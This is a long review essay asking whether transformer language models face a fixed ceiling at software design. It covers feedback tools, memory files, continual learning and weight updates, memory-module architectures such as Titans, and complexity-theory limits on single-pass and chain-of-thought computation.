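A good test of the training explanation would be to reward a model for maintainable code and then have independent programmers modify its code months later. No one seems to have done this yet. Kadam found that maintainability rises with general capability across thirteen current models. This is evidence against a fixed ceiling on maintainability, but it is also somewhat at odds with the idea that models improve only at what companies reward, unless companies have been privately rewarding code quality.

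### Giving the model better feedback

Perhaps models are already able to improve a design but can't detect what is wrong with it. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) gave an agent 24,620 short programs to refactor, meaning to restructure without changing what they do. The agent refactored each program twice with the same model, once without help and once when it could consult a tool that lists structural faults and scores the code from 1 to 10. A refactoring counted as effective if the program's score rose and it still passed tests hidden from the agent.

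With the tool, the share of effective refactorings rose by 21 to 26 percentage points, depending on the programming language. The agent moved from cosmetic edits, such as renaming, towards restructuring. It also used three to five times as many tokens and introduced new faults in how parts of the code depend on each other. On the worst code, the tool made success less likely.

The same tool guided the agent and graded its work, so it is hard to know how much of this is better design. Kadam found that when models revised their code in response to an analyser, the analyser found fewer issues, but an automated judge rated the code lower for every model. Hagatulah and colleagues also used single-file contest solutions, which have no wider architecture to preserve. Feedback clearly changes what a model does, but it is still unclear whether the resulting code is easier to maintain.

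### Files as the lasting model

The external-memory argument answers the claim that rereading text cannot replace a persistent mental model by treating the language model and its files as one system. A design document can record why a module exists, the version history shows what people tried before, and a test fails when someone breaks a forgotten requirement. An agent can revise all of these and use them months later, which is what a persistent mental model is supposed to allow. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) holds that such a workspace shapes an agent's practical intelligence as much as the underlying model does.

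Programmers already work this way. A guide from Zed recommends agreeing on a plan with the agent and saving it in a file, where it becomes "reliable context" for later requests. The guide also says that deciding what counts as correct takes human judgement, so the file preserves a person's thinking as well as the agent's.

Naur would object that a document can hold only part of a theory. He claims that nobody can revive a program from documentation alone, so one clear success would refute the claim. A newcomer would have to work from only the documents and code, without help from the original programmers. The newcomer would have to meet demands that the documents did not foresee, and keep doing so long enough for any bad design to cause visible problems. The original team could then judge, without knowing who made each change, whether the changes extended the design or merely patched it.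 A control group with only the code would show whether the documents made the difference.

The closest example so far is SMART, a software library that estimates how fast machine-learning systems will run. According to *Design Docs Are All You Need* (2026), SMART's main repository contains almost no code. It holds 50 design documents totaling about 9,000 lines, and agents rebuild the whole library from them whenever they change. Each rebuild takes 1.5 to 3 hours and costs about $100. The rebuilt versions match hand-checked reference results to within rounding error.

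This is strong evidence that documents can contain enough information to build a substantial working program. The documents include worked examples with intermediate values and exact expected results, which prose specifications often lack. Rebuilding also prevents the kind of decay that ruined Naur's compiler, because it discards old patches.

But people still write and edit the documents. When an agent struggles with a passage, a log records it and a person can clarify the text. The people who decide how to change the documents may have the theory that Naur described. Naur advised discarding a dead program and starting again, which is close to what SMART does every time. A harder test would have agents revise the documents without these people, for a kind of hardware that nobody had anticipated.

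### Experiments with and without notes

The largest clear gain from external memory comes from games. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that doesn't tell the player the rules. The score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how few actions it takes compared with people. GPT-5.5 played each game five times under each of two conditions. In the baseline, it could write its own notes and programs. When the software also recorded every action and its result in a file the agent could search, the average score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%.

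The agent's score depended heavily on how it could use the log. When it could only read the file, it scored 23.1%, no better than the baseline. Adding text search raised this to 27.2%, and adding Python raised it to 38.3%. In one game, the agent wrote a simulator of the rules and kept this model of the game in a file, extending it as later levels introduced new rules and using it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. The agent scored 100% on all five runs of that game, against 34.2% without the log.

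The agent's own notes were less valuable. Erasing all its files except the log after every call lowered the score only from 41.2% to 40.7%. Without the log, erasing the files lowered it by about four points.

For ordinary software issues, the results are mostly negative. Many projects now include a file, often called AGENTS.md, that describes the codebase to agents. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from less familiar ones. Compared with having no file, files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 on the second, while files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the files raised costs by about 20% or more.

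*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable effect on correctness either, in 288 runs with two agents on 17 tasks. The experiment was small, so it could only rule out effects larger than about 10 to 15 points. The causes of the agents' failures are more informative. The failures came from problems with designing features, choosing patterns and connecting the parts correctly, not from missing facts about the codebase. This is evidence against the view that missing private knowledge is the main obstacle, at least on tasks of this size.

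Memory of earlier work has done little better. *VibeMemBench* (2026) has 111 tasks from 90 codebases, and includes only tasks where a lesson from earlier work had helped a reference model. When five other models were given the same lessons and ran every task four times, their success rates rose by between 0 and 4.5 points, and every confidence interval included zero. When existing memory systems had to store and find the lessons themselves, 11 of 12 combinations of model and memory system did no better than the model without memory. In *REM* (2026), a more selective memory raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on 99 tasks from 24.9% to 27.6%, a difference of fewer than three tasks.

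Memory helped much more in the games than in repair tasks because the agent had to discover the games' rules and had no other record of them. In a repair task, the code already contains most of what the agent needs, and the agent can read it within one session. Longer projects look more like the games. In *Harness-of-Harness* (2026), agents build software over repeated rounds, and stopping them from updating the plan lowered scores by 8.13 points. In *TSFLab* (2026), agents without a structured store of knowledge reused less existing code and wrote more complicated code. This is the design failure Naur described, although the comparison covers only four tasks with three attempts each.

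The null results come from tasks that hardly need a lasting model of the project, so they don't refute the external-memory argument. They refute only the casual version, in which adding a file of notes about a project makes an agent understand it. Written advice about code quality has a similar limit. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), where agents repeatedly extend their own programs, such advice improved the first version but did not stop the code from getting worse.

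### Does needing a scaffold prove a lack?

Defenders of the architectural view could accept all the gains and still object that if a model needs logs, planners, analysers and memory files to do what a person does with a notebook, the tools are making up for something the network lacks.

This is partly true, because a transformer with fixed weights needs somewhere outside the network to keep lasting records. But a model that designs well with files would still disprove the claim that the architecture sets a fixed ceiling. Only the claim that a model can't design well unaided would remain, and that is also true of most people working on a large program.

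The scaffold doesn't have to be elaborate. Fox and colleagues' system scored 41.2% with a prompt of about 30 lines. A rival system using the same model scored 45.1%, but it had a prompt of about 600 lines, helper scripts and two extra agents, and it used 5.8 times as many tokens. Training can also move work from the scaffold into the model. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to determine when to compact its context.

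The objection is stronger when the scaffold includes a person's judgement. A log that records everything contains no insight into the game, so GPT-5.5 has to supply that itself. But people have put a great deal of their own insight about the program into SMART's design documents. If agents can design well only from documents that people keep correcting, their success will show that models can use a theory, but not that they can build one.

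## The case that models need learning that lasts

Perhaps language models can build a theory of a program but can't keep it. On this view, an agent that spends an hour in a codebase may reach much of the understanding that Naur described, then lose it when the session ends. Better training and notes would help, but the agent would need learning that lasts to build on that understanding for months, as a programmer does.

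### A new theory every session

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, agrees with Naur that the main product of programming is the programmer's understanding. One of his two reasons for thinking that agents can acquire this understanding is that they make working changes to codebases, which seems to take a theory. Goedecke grants that this is weak evidence, because the agent could be matching the program to similar ones in its training data, or forming small local theories that work only until too many of them pile up.

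The other reason comes from agents' logs, in which an agent proposes a hypothesis about how the system works, tries to confirm or refute it, revises it and repeats. Goedecke usually races one or more agents when he debugs a program, and sometimes they win. He refuses to believe they could do this in a codebase of a million lines without building a theory. He doesn't much care whether it is a "real" theory, which some people would say only human minds have, or a synthetic equivalent, provided the agent tests hypotheses and answers questions about the system correctly.

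Goedecke complains that agents can't retain the theories they build. They start every run from scratch, so they are always like a programmer who inherits a program from a team that has left. He thinks Naur exaggerated how hard that is, at least for large programs, but still calls it "kind of a minor miracle" that agents do as well as they do. He expects the next big advance to be a way of keeping theories for longer, perhaps by letting agents change their own weights or by giving them contexts long enough for weeks of work.

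Goedecke says he rejects about 80% of what agents produce because it doesn't fit his mental model of the system, and only about 10% ends up in a change that he submits. This raises doubt about whether agents build sound theories within a session. Their theories may be poor, or they may be good for an hour's work and lack only what Goedecke has learned over a much longer time. His figures don't distinguish between these explanations, because they compare the agents with someone who already knows the system. A fairer comparison would be with a capable programmer who had never seen it. If the agent and the newcomer did equally well after a few hours, and only the newcomer improved over the following months, Goedecke would be right.

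The debugging evidence is also narrower than his conclusion. To find a fault, a programmer has to know what the code does, but not necessarily why it was designed that way or how the design should change in the future.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel made a broader version of the argument in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. His main complaint was that they stayed at five, whereas a human editor notices small things, works out what the audience likes and gets better every month.

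Patel says that users can teach a language model only by improving its instructions, and compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. When a student makes a mistake on the first try, the teacher sends the student away, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become.

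He noticed that models do learn within a session. After he rewrote several paragraphs of an essay himself, the model began to make good suggestions for the next one, but it had lost this grasp of his style by the end of the session. Compacting the session into a summary didn't solve the problem either. Claude Code would often undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the reason for it wasn't in the summary.

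Playing the saxophone is a misleading comparison for software because it is a bodily skill that nobody can put into words. Patel partly concedes this when he predicts that summaries will be brittle "outside of software engineering", which relies heavily on text. His strongest evidence here is the lost optimisation, but a sentence in a file might have prevented that loss.

In a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the idea that reinforcement learning differs in kind from human learning. He guessed that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models could do the same, but they are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, which are both differences of degree. Greenblatt also thought that a lack of lasting learning was usually not what held agents back in 2025, when they could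 not match three hours of a human programmer's work. Agents have improved greatly since then, so it is a more plausible bottleneck now.

Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added an argument from how AI companies spend their money. They were paying for custom training environments to teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, which would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job. He also described a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. But every laboratory prepares its slides differently and has hundreds of such tasks, and no one will build a training pipeline for each. The same could be said of a company's coding conventions.

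Patel expected companies to release something called continual learning in 2026, but he thought human-level learning on the job would take another five to ten years. He also found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover how to create that ability.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, has since changed his mind and now expects superintelligence by 2030, largely because AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. He also thinks models that excel only at well-defined problems could still improve the methods that produce better models, because AI research has many measurable targets. But eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still held that models lack basic learning abilities, and observed that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but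 "can't be my video editor".

If Patel is right on both points, a system can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics without learning that lasts. He grants that AI has progressed more on problems with checkable answers, such as finding counterexamples, than on developing new theories. Theory-building could require lasting learning, but it could instead require something else, such as a way to tell which questions are worth asking.

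### Keeping the whole history

The simplest remedy is the long context that Goedecke mentions. An agent that never has to compact its context never loses the reasons behind its earlier decisions. If a job produces 30,000 tokens a day, a window of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days of work, easily long enough for a new hire to become an experienced colleague.

A context window of 15 million tokens would require a key-value cache of 4.9 terabytes in Llama 3 70B, at 0.33 MB per token, and about one terabyte in DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its cache. An operator could store that much, but the model would have to read from it to generate each new token. Coding agents also process text quickly, and one that handled a million new tokens a day would fill the window in about two weeks. Even if the model could find the right passage in the window, that would not be the same as having learned from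 it.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the underlying gap as the lack of any pathway from a model's context to its weights.

### Writing experience into the weights

Fine-tuning can provide that pathway. The operator takes text from the model's recent work, measures how badly the model predicts each token, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Researchers call this test-time training when it happens during use, on the input the model is working on. Some versions of test-time training restore the original weights before the next input, so they don't provide lasting learning.

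The changes take up little storage. A common method, LoRA, keeps a large table of weights fixed and adds the product of two thin tables to it. With thin tables 16 numbers wide, the additions for all the layers of Llama 3 70B would total about 0.4 GB, roughly a hundredth of the cache for a novel-length text. The bigger problem is that new learning damages old knowledge, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

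A toy memory shows why this happens. The memory is a list of numbers, m, and it answers a query k with m·k, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Setting m equal to a stores the answer 1 for the query a, because a·a = 1. The memory now has to store the answer 0 for a similar query b, where b·b = 1 and a·b = 0.6. It currently answers 0.6 for b. Subtracting 0.6b from m corrects this, but it also lowers the answer for a from 1 to 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. A language model has far more numbers, but it also uses the same weights for many purposes.

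In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured the damage with invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They wrote twenty facts into a small model, Qwen3-4B, one after another. Then they asked it new questions about the first nineteen, some of which required reasoning, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

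The final model answered 1% of the questions correctly when the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and 46% when it used 24 varied examples of each fact. The original model scored 91% with the fact placed in its prompt, although the marking was more lenient. So for using a single fact, putting it in the context was still far more reliable than changing the weights.

How well a model could still answer questions about an old fact depended mainly on how it learned later ones. O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on one fact and then on ten more. If the later training used fixed statements, the model answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact, however it had learned that fact. If the later training used varied examples, it answered 44% to 48%. Training on a fixed statement had also made the model assign that statement a higher likelihood, and a median of 69% of this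 increase remained even for facts the model could no longer answer any questions about. This suggests that later training often makes knowledge unusable without erasing it, in which case better methods might recover it.

The value of varied examples is also a reason to have models write their own. In SEAL, a method that researchers at MIT published in 2025, this works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes training material about it, for example a list of its implications.
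2. A small round of fine-tuning on that material updates the weights.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kind of material that led to better answers.

This takes a lot of compute, because every candidate set of material needs its own round of fine-tuning. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) has the model learn where in its weights to make each update. The reward measures both how well the model acquires the new text and how much it forgets. Each update also changes the model that chooses where to make the next one, so training has to produce a model that still chooses well after many updates.

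In November, Jiajun Fan and colleagues had a model edit its weights directly. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model, which has 27 billion weights, studied its own failures on mathematics problems. It found a direction in its internal vectors that separated finished answers from those that ran out of tokens, then weakened that direction. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes another test, in which the model repaired a deliberately broken version of itself. These edits fixed faults in the model, whereas learning why a company's billing system has two databases would mean adding knowledge.

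### Keeping old knowledge while changing it

A theory of a program has to be stable and open to revision. The programmer must remember the reasons for old decisions and notice when one of them no longer holds. Harrington and colleagues tested both requirements by comparing eight methods on Qwen3-8B, and none did well throughout.

The model learned to use tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions. One method, GEPA, improves the model's written instructions without changing its weights. It raised the finance score by almost 40% during that stage, but almost all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage. Self-distillation, which trains the model on new material while keeping its answers close to its earlier ones, was the only method that left the model at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

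The methods ranked differently when Harrington and colleagues taught the model facts that had changed on Wikipedia. Self-distillation now did badly, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning handled this test better than the other methods that change all the weights, and improved on the starting level by 1.6 points on average. But it did poorly on a third test, predicting share prices from company filings, where the reward was noisy.

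If learning a program's design resembles these tests, an operator would need to know in advance whether the model should preserve what it knows or revise it, and real projects constantly require both. The results come from a single small model that wrote no chain of thought, so a larger one might do better. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. He and his colleagues developed it for a related problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new.

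### Memory modules that change as the model reads

Other researchers leave most of the weights fixed and add a part that changes with every stretch of text. The basic version is the fixed-size state found in many hybrid models. It starts as an empty table M. For each token, the layer multiplies the key by the value to make a table of the same size, and adds it to M:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀvₜ.

To read from the memory, the layer multiplies a query by M. The table never grows, so a long text takes no more storage than a short one. But everything goes into the same table, so old entries blur together as it fills up, much as in the toy memory. Newer designs let parts of the table fade, or remove the old value for a key before writing a new one.

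Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, replace the table with a small neural network that trains itself while the model reads. Given a key, the network tries to produce the matching value, and the size of its error determines how much it changes. Behrouz and colleagues call this surprise. The update is

Sₜ = ηSₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓ

Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ,

where M stands for the memory network's weights, ℓ is its error on the current token, and ∇ℓ shows how the error changes with each weight. The term ηSₜ₋₁ carries over some of the earlier surprise, because the important details often come just after a surprising event. The factor (1 − α) makes old memories fade. The model learns during its main training how to set η, θ and α for each token, so it can hold on to one passage and let another go.

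*Decision Titan* (2026) summarises three ways to connect this memory to a transformer. The model can add what it retrieves to the input to attention, use it to scale attention's output, or pass everything through the memory as an extra layer. Nested Learning, a later proposal from Google, uses several memories that update at different speeds, so that the fast ones adapt to the current text and the slow ones retain useful information for longer.

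Titans needs extra computation for this memory because it trains the memory network as it reads, and it loses detail because a network of fixed size can't hold everything. An operator could save the network at the end of one session and load it at the start of the next. But Behrouz and colleagues designed it to use information from further back in one long input, and they tested it on inputs of more than two million tokens, not on weeks of separate tasks.

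### Hidden states that skip the text

Several designs let a model pass its upper layers' results back to the lower layers without first turning them into a token.

A recurrent-depth model runs the same block of layers several times on each token, feeding each result into the next pass. This allows more steps of reasoning without more weights or written text, but takes more computation. With a latent chain of thought, the model uses its final vector as the next input instead of turning it into a word. In a model the size of Llama 3 70B, that vector takes up 16 KB, while a token's ID takes about two bytes. The vector could therefore carry much more information, such as several possible next steps at once. But training is harder to run in parallel, because each step has to wait for the previous vector, and people can't read the reasoning. Greenblatt suggested in 2025 that continual learning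 might come from hidden states of this kind, and warned that they would greatly increase the risk of misalignment.

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) departs further from the standard design by basing its model on neurons that influence their neighbours. The model has one set of connections fixed by training and another that changes during use. When activity in neuron i leads to activity in neuron j, the connection from i to j gets stronger. There can be as many changing connections as fixed ones, so this working memory can be about as large as the trained model. Kosowski and colleagues found individual connections that strengthened whenever a specific concept came up. However, they describe this memory as lasting up to hundreds of tokens, far fewer than an ordinary context window holds.

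These designs could help with Byrnes's worry that a transformer cannot build concepts on top of one another without writing them down. They would help Goedecke's agent resume its work on Monday only if someone saved the state over the weekend, and an operator can already save an ordinary cache in the same way.

### How the new designs compare with transformers

Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans beats transformers with the same context window, but is only "competitive" with transformers whose window holds the entire text. So the memory makes up for much of what a short window cuts off, but this doesn't show that it helps a model better understand text that is available to both models.

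Google had not released the code for Titans, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built their own version for *Titans Revisited*. They trained it and a similar transformer to fill in missing words in news articles, with the same computing budget. The results were nearly equal. Titans scored 0.0431 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.0420 for the transformer, but its accuracy was slightly lower, at 5.51% against 5.58%. Without the memory, its F1 fell to 0.0399. The memory helped mainly by making up for what was lost when each text was split into chunks of 32 tokens.

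Di Nepi and colleagues then tested learning after training by freezing everything except the memory and updating the memory on new articles. After 50 passes through the data, the scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and they later got slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the memory changed in ways the frozen part could not use. If so, adding a memory module to a finished transformer won't be enough, and the two will have to learn together. But the models were tiny and scored very low, so a larger system might behave differently.

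Kosowski and colleagues compared Dragon Hatchling with transformers of the 2019 GPT-2 design. When trained on the same data, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion weights, the two performed about equally well on language and translation. This is a good result for such an unusual design, but it gives no reason to think that transformers were missing something.

These comparisons test next-word prediction, retrieval, translation, film recommendations and similar tasks, not software design or the formation of new concepts. The closest to long work is an experiment by Harrington and colleagues in which agents carried out chains of dependent steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Written guidance from earlier attempts raised one model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning a smaller model on a stronger agent's successful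 runs raised its success from zero to 40.0%, but it completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains. Both text and weights can preserve useful experience, but neither made these small models reliable for even ten steps.

### Is anyone using it?

Public evidence doesn't make clear whether any leading AI company had, by late 2026, deployed a model that updates its weights from each customer's work. The best-documented close case is Composer, the coding model from Cursor, which makes a code editor. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, an account of a panel discussion that Patel hosted in September, Cursor evaluates an updated model every five hours and deploys it if it does better on internal tests. Retraining one model frequently still falls short of providing an agent that remembers why a team chose a particular database.

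Charlie O'Neill, who led the Zorvathine study, told the panel that when a company uses fine-tuning or distillation to adapt a model to a single customer, the model loses general abilities after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it preserves those abilities but adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra added that a model that keeps training indefinitely eventually stops improving, which is why companies train a new one.

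For now, products mostly use files. The page for the same discussion, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), includes a sponsor's message about an AI assistant that suggests video edits using "a file of my preferences". Two months later, Patel said that GPT-6 could not be his video editor, so the file was apparently not enough.

### Does a better design prove that the old one had a ceiling?

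If a new architecture turned out to be much better at designing software, that wouldn't prove that the transformer had been the obstacle.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better recipes, which include architecture, optimisers and other settings, made training 3.7 times as efficient, and better data made it 12 times as efficient. The old recipe therefore needs 3.7 times as much computation to do equally well. This is a real disadvantage, but it doesn't show a limit on what the old recipe can achieve, since the figure makes sense only if the old recipe can catch up.

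To distinguish a ceiling from inefficiency, let r(p) be the computation that the old design needs to reach performance p, divided by what the new design needs. If r stays around 4 however high p goes, the old design is inefficient but has no ceiling. If r grows without limit as p approaches some level that the new design passes, the old design has a ceiling at that level. A comparison at one budget gives only one value of r, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Small experiments can also understate an advantage. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations do little or even harm at small scale and help more as training grows. So the near ties for Titans and Dragon Hatchling don't show that such designs would make no difference in a frontier model.

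The more basic mistake is to treat frozen weights as part of the transformer, when freezing them is a choice about how to run a model, made for good reasons of cost and reliability. O'Neill et al. and Harrington et al. updated the weights of ordinary transformers. If a transformer that learned this way became a good software designer, that would show that Goedecke was right about what models were missing and that the architecture was not the cause.

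To test whether a new architecture or continued weight updates matter more, researchers could train a transformer and a memory-based model on the same data with the same amount of computation. Each model would then maintain a private codebase for several months, once with frozen weights and once with weights that update, with access to the same files in both runs. Programmers who know the codebase would judge the designs without knowing which system produced them. If updating helped both models equally, the weakness would come from a lack of lasting learning. If only the memory-based model improved, and its lead kept growing in larger versions, that would be a serious case against the transformer.

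## What theorems prove about transformers and long reasoning

A theorem would be the best evidence that the transformer sets a fixed ceiling, because it would also cover models that nobody has built yet. The existing theorems about what transformers cannot do concern how many steps of a calculation a transformer can carry out one after another, which is a narrower question than whether it can design software. The limit changes once the model is allowed to write down intermediate steps.

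### One pass has a fixed depth

A model with 80 layers applies 80 layers to every token, whether the text has ten tokens or a million. A longer text makes the calculation wider, because there are more tokens to attend to, but not deeper.

Complexity theorists study this kind of limit with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates that turns input bits into an output, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input grows and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. Each gate can take any number of inputs, so a single majority gate can cover the whole text. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2025), theorists typically use TC⁰ as a rough model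 of neural networks. Even with fixed depth, these circuits can multiply long numbers and sort lists.

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that TC⁰ circuits can compute anything that a transformer computes in a single pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) restates the conditions, which are that the number of layers is fixed and that the number of bits in each of the network's internal values grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. Real models normally meet the second condition easily, since they use the same number of bits for every text.

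*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks tasks by how a program's variables change. The easiest level has only constants, the next has variables that get new values, the third has updates such as x = x + 5, and the hardest has variables that swap values. If a standard transformer does all its arithmetic with a fixed number of bits, one pass may be able to solve only the easiest level for every input length, depending on how the network rounds its sums. If precision instead grows logarithmically with input length, one pass might reach the third level.

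### Five cups

Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row and somebody keeps swapping two of them. What order do they end up in? Take four swaps: places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 5, then 3 and 4. Following them in turn gives

ABCDE → BACDE → BCADE → ECADB → ECDAB.

This way, a thousand swaps take a thousand steps. But a person can work out the combined effect of two swaps without knowing where the cups are. The first two swaps send the cup in place 1 to place 3 and move the cups in places 2 and 3 to places 1 and 2. The last two exchange the cups in places 1 and 5, and those in places 3 and 4. Two people could work out these two effects at the same time and then combine them. Each round of combining halves the number of moves left, so a thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) uses the same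 method for tracing five tangled lines across a picture.

The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, and the depth of a TC⁰ circuit can't grow. A cleverer circuit might need only a fixed number of rounds, and nobody has ruled that out. But in 1986 David Barrington showed that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve using gates with two inputs. If TC⁰ circuits could track five cups, they could solve everything in NC¹. The standard conjecture is that they can't, which would mean that one pass of a transformer can't track five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. Constant depth is enough to track four cups.

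The conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ was still an assumption in November, when the paper on state tracking relied on it. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls proving strong limits on TC⁰ circuits a central open problem, and such limits are missing even for circuits three gates deep. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted another conjecture in complexity theory, the widely held Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain logic problems need exponential time. If TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be equal, this obstacle would go away, but that wouldn't show that a transformer can track the cups, because Merrill and Sabharwal proved only an upper limit on what transformers can compute.

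He and colleagues study series of random rearrangements of five items, each drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. Assuming the same conjecture, they show that once the series is long enough, no circuit of fixed depth, and therefore no single pass, finds the final order noticeably more often than a random guess, which is right one time in 60.

A "long enough" series could be very long, though. Twenty rounds cover a million swaps, so a network that needed four layers per round could handle them in a single pass with 80 layers. The theorem shows that no single depth works for every length, but it doesn't rule out success at the lengths a model will meet in practice. Trained models fall well short of this. When He and colleagues trained small transformers to answer immediately, accuracy collapsed once the series became too long for the network, although models with more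 layers could handle longer series.

Some hybrid models have layers without this limit. A Gated DeltaNet layer, for example, updates its fixed-size table S by

Sₜ = α(I − βkkᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βkvᵀ,

where k and v are the token's key and value, I is the table that leaves everything unchanged, and α and β are numbers that the layer sets. Let α = 1, β = 2, v = 0 and k = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2. Then the factor in brackets exchanges the first two rows of S and leaves the others alone. If each row stands for a cup, one token carries out one swap. With β allowed to go up to 2, such layers can express every task in the hierarchy, including the swaps. So architecture does make a real difference to what a model can do in one pass. In practice, the pretrained open models in the same study, hybrids among them, failed completely on the hardest level.

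### Writing the order down

If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, it needs only the previous order and the next swap to work out the next order. There are 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries covers every case, and a small network can store that. Each written order goes back in at the first layer. After a thousand swaps, the information has been through a thousand successive passes, or up to 80,000 layers in an 80-layer model. The total depth grows with the number of swaps, so the obstacle from TC⁰ no longer applies.

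The same idea works for other problems. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites Merrill and Sabharwal's 2024 proof that transformers with logarithmic precision and a chain of thought can solve any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. The chain records the computer's steps one by one, so it needs only polynomially many tokens.

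He and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which a trained model's chain is erased and replaced with filler or a restatement of the question. They proved that the model can then compute only what a shallow circuit can, whatever its training. Their small transformers, tested on series of 8 to 128 rearrangements, were always right with the chain and fell to chance without it. Only chains with one step for each rearrangement solved the task, and shorter ones failed. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, open reasoning models with up to 32 billion weights lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy when the chain was erased. Shuffling the chain's tokens did as much harm as erasing it, while shuffling its sentences did none.

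So people who say that a transformer works over its own text are right about problems like this one, because the steps that build on each other have to pass through the text. But writing out those steps also removes the limit. Byrnes had conceded this, since his objection was about understanding.

The cups are also an unusually easy case, because an order of five cups takes less than seven bits and fits into one token. The state of a large program doesn't fit, and writing all of it out after every change would take far too many tokens, so a practical chain would record only what changed. The model then has to find the latest entry for each item among many old ones, which is itself a problem.

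### A fixed transformer and an agent

According to Qiao and colleagues, most results like the theorem about polynomial time also allow a different transformer for each maximum input length. They asked whether one fixed transformer with a chain of thought could imitate a given computer on inputs of any length, and proved three negative results.

The first theorem is about transformers that compute with a fixed number of digits. Each extra 1 in the sum 1 + 1 + … + 1 changes the answer, so the model has to give a different answer for every length. But with limited digits, the codes that mark a token's position eventually repeat, and small attention weights round to zero. Beyond some length the model can't give all of these sums different answers, so it can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length, and neither can a laptop, because its memory is finite.

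The second result allows unlimited precision but requires the model to prefer the right token by some fixed margin. Qiao and colleagues prove that changing one token, other than the last, in a text of length n changes the final output by at most

C (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where L is the number of layers and C depends on the model. As n grows, this goes to zero. A single changed digit can alter a sum, but in a long enough text it no longer moves the output by the required margin.

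For a deep network, the formula implies almost nothing about texts of realistic length, although Qiao and colleagues present it partly as a practical warning about long contexts. With 80 layers and C = 1, the bound doesn't fall below 1 until the text has about 10²¹² tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A model may well lose sensitivity much earlier, but that would need a different explanation.

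The third result does not require a margin. If the number of different chains the model may use grows slowly enough with the input's length, randomized training has zero probability of producing a transformer that is right on every input. Whether a transformer with unlimited precision could do this without any such conditions is still open.

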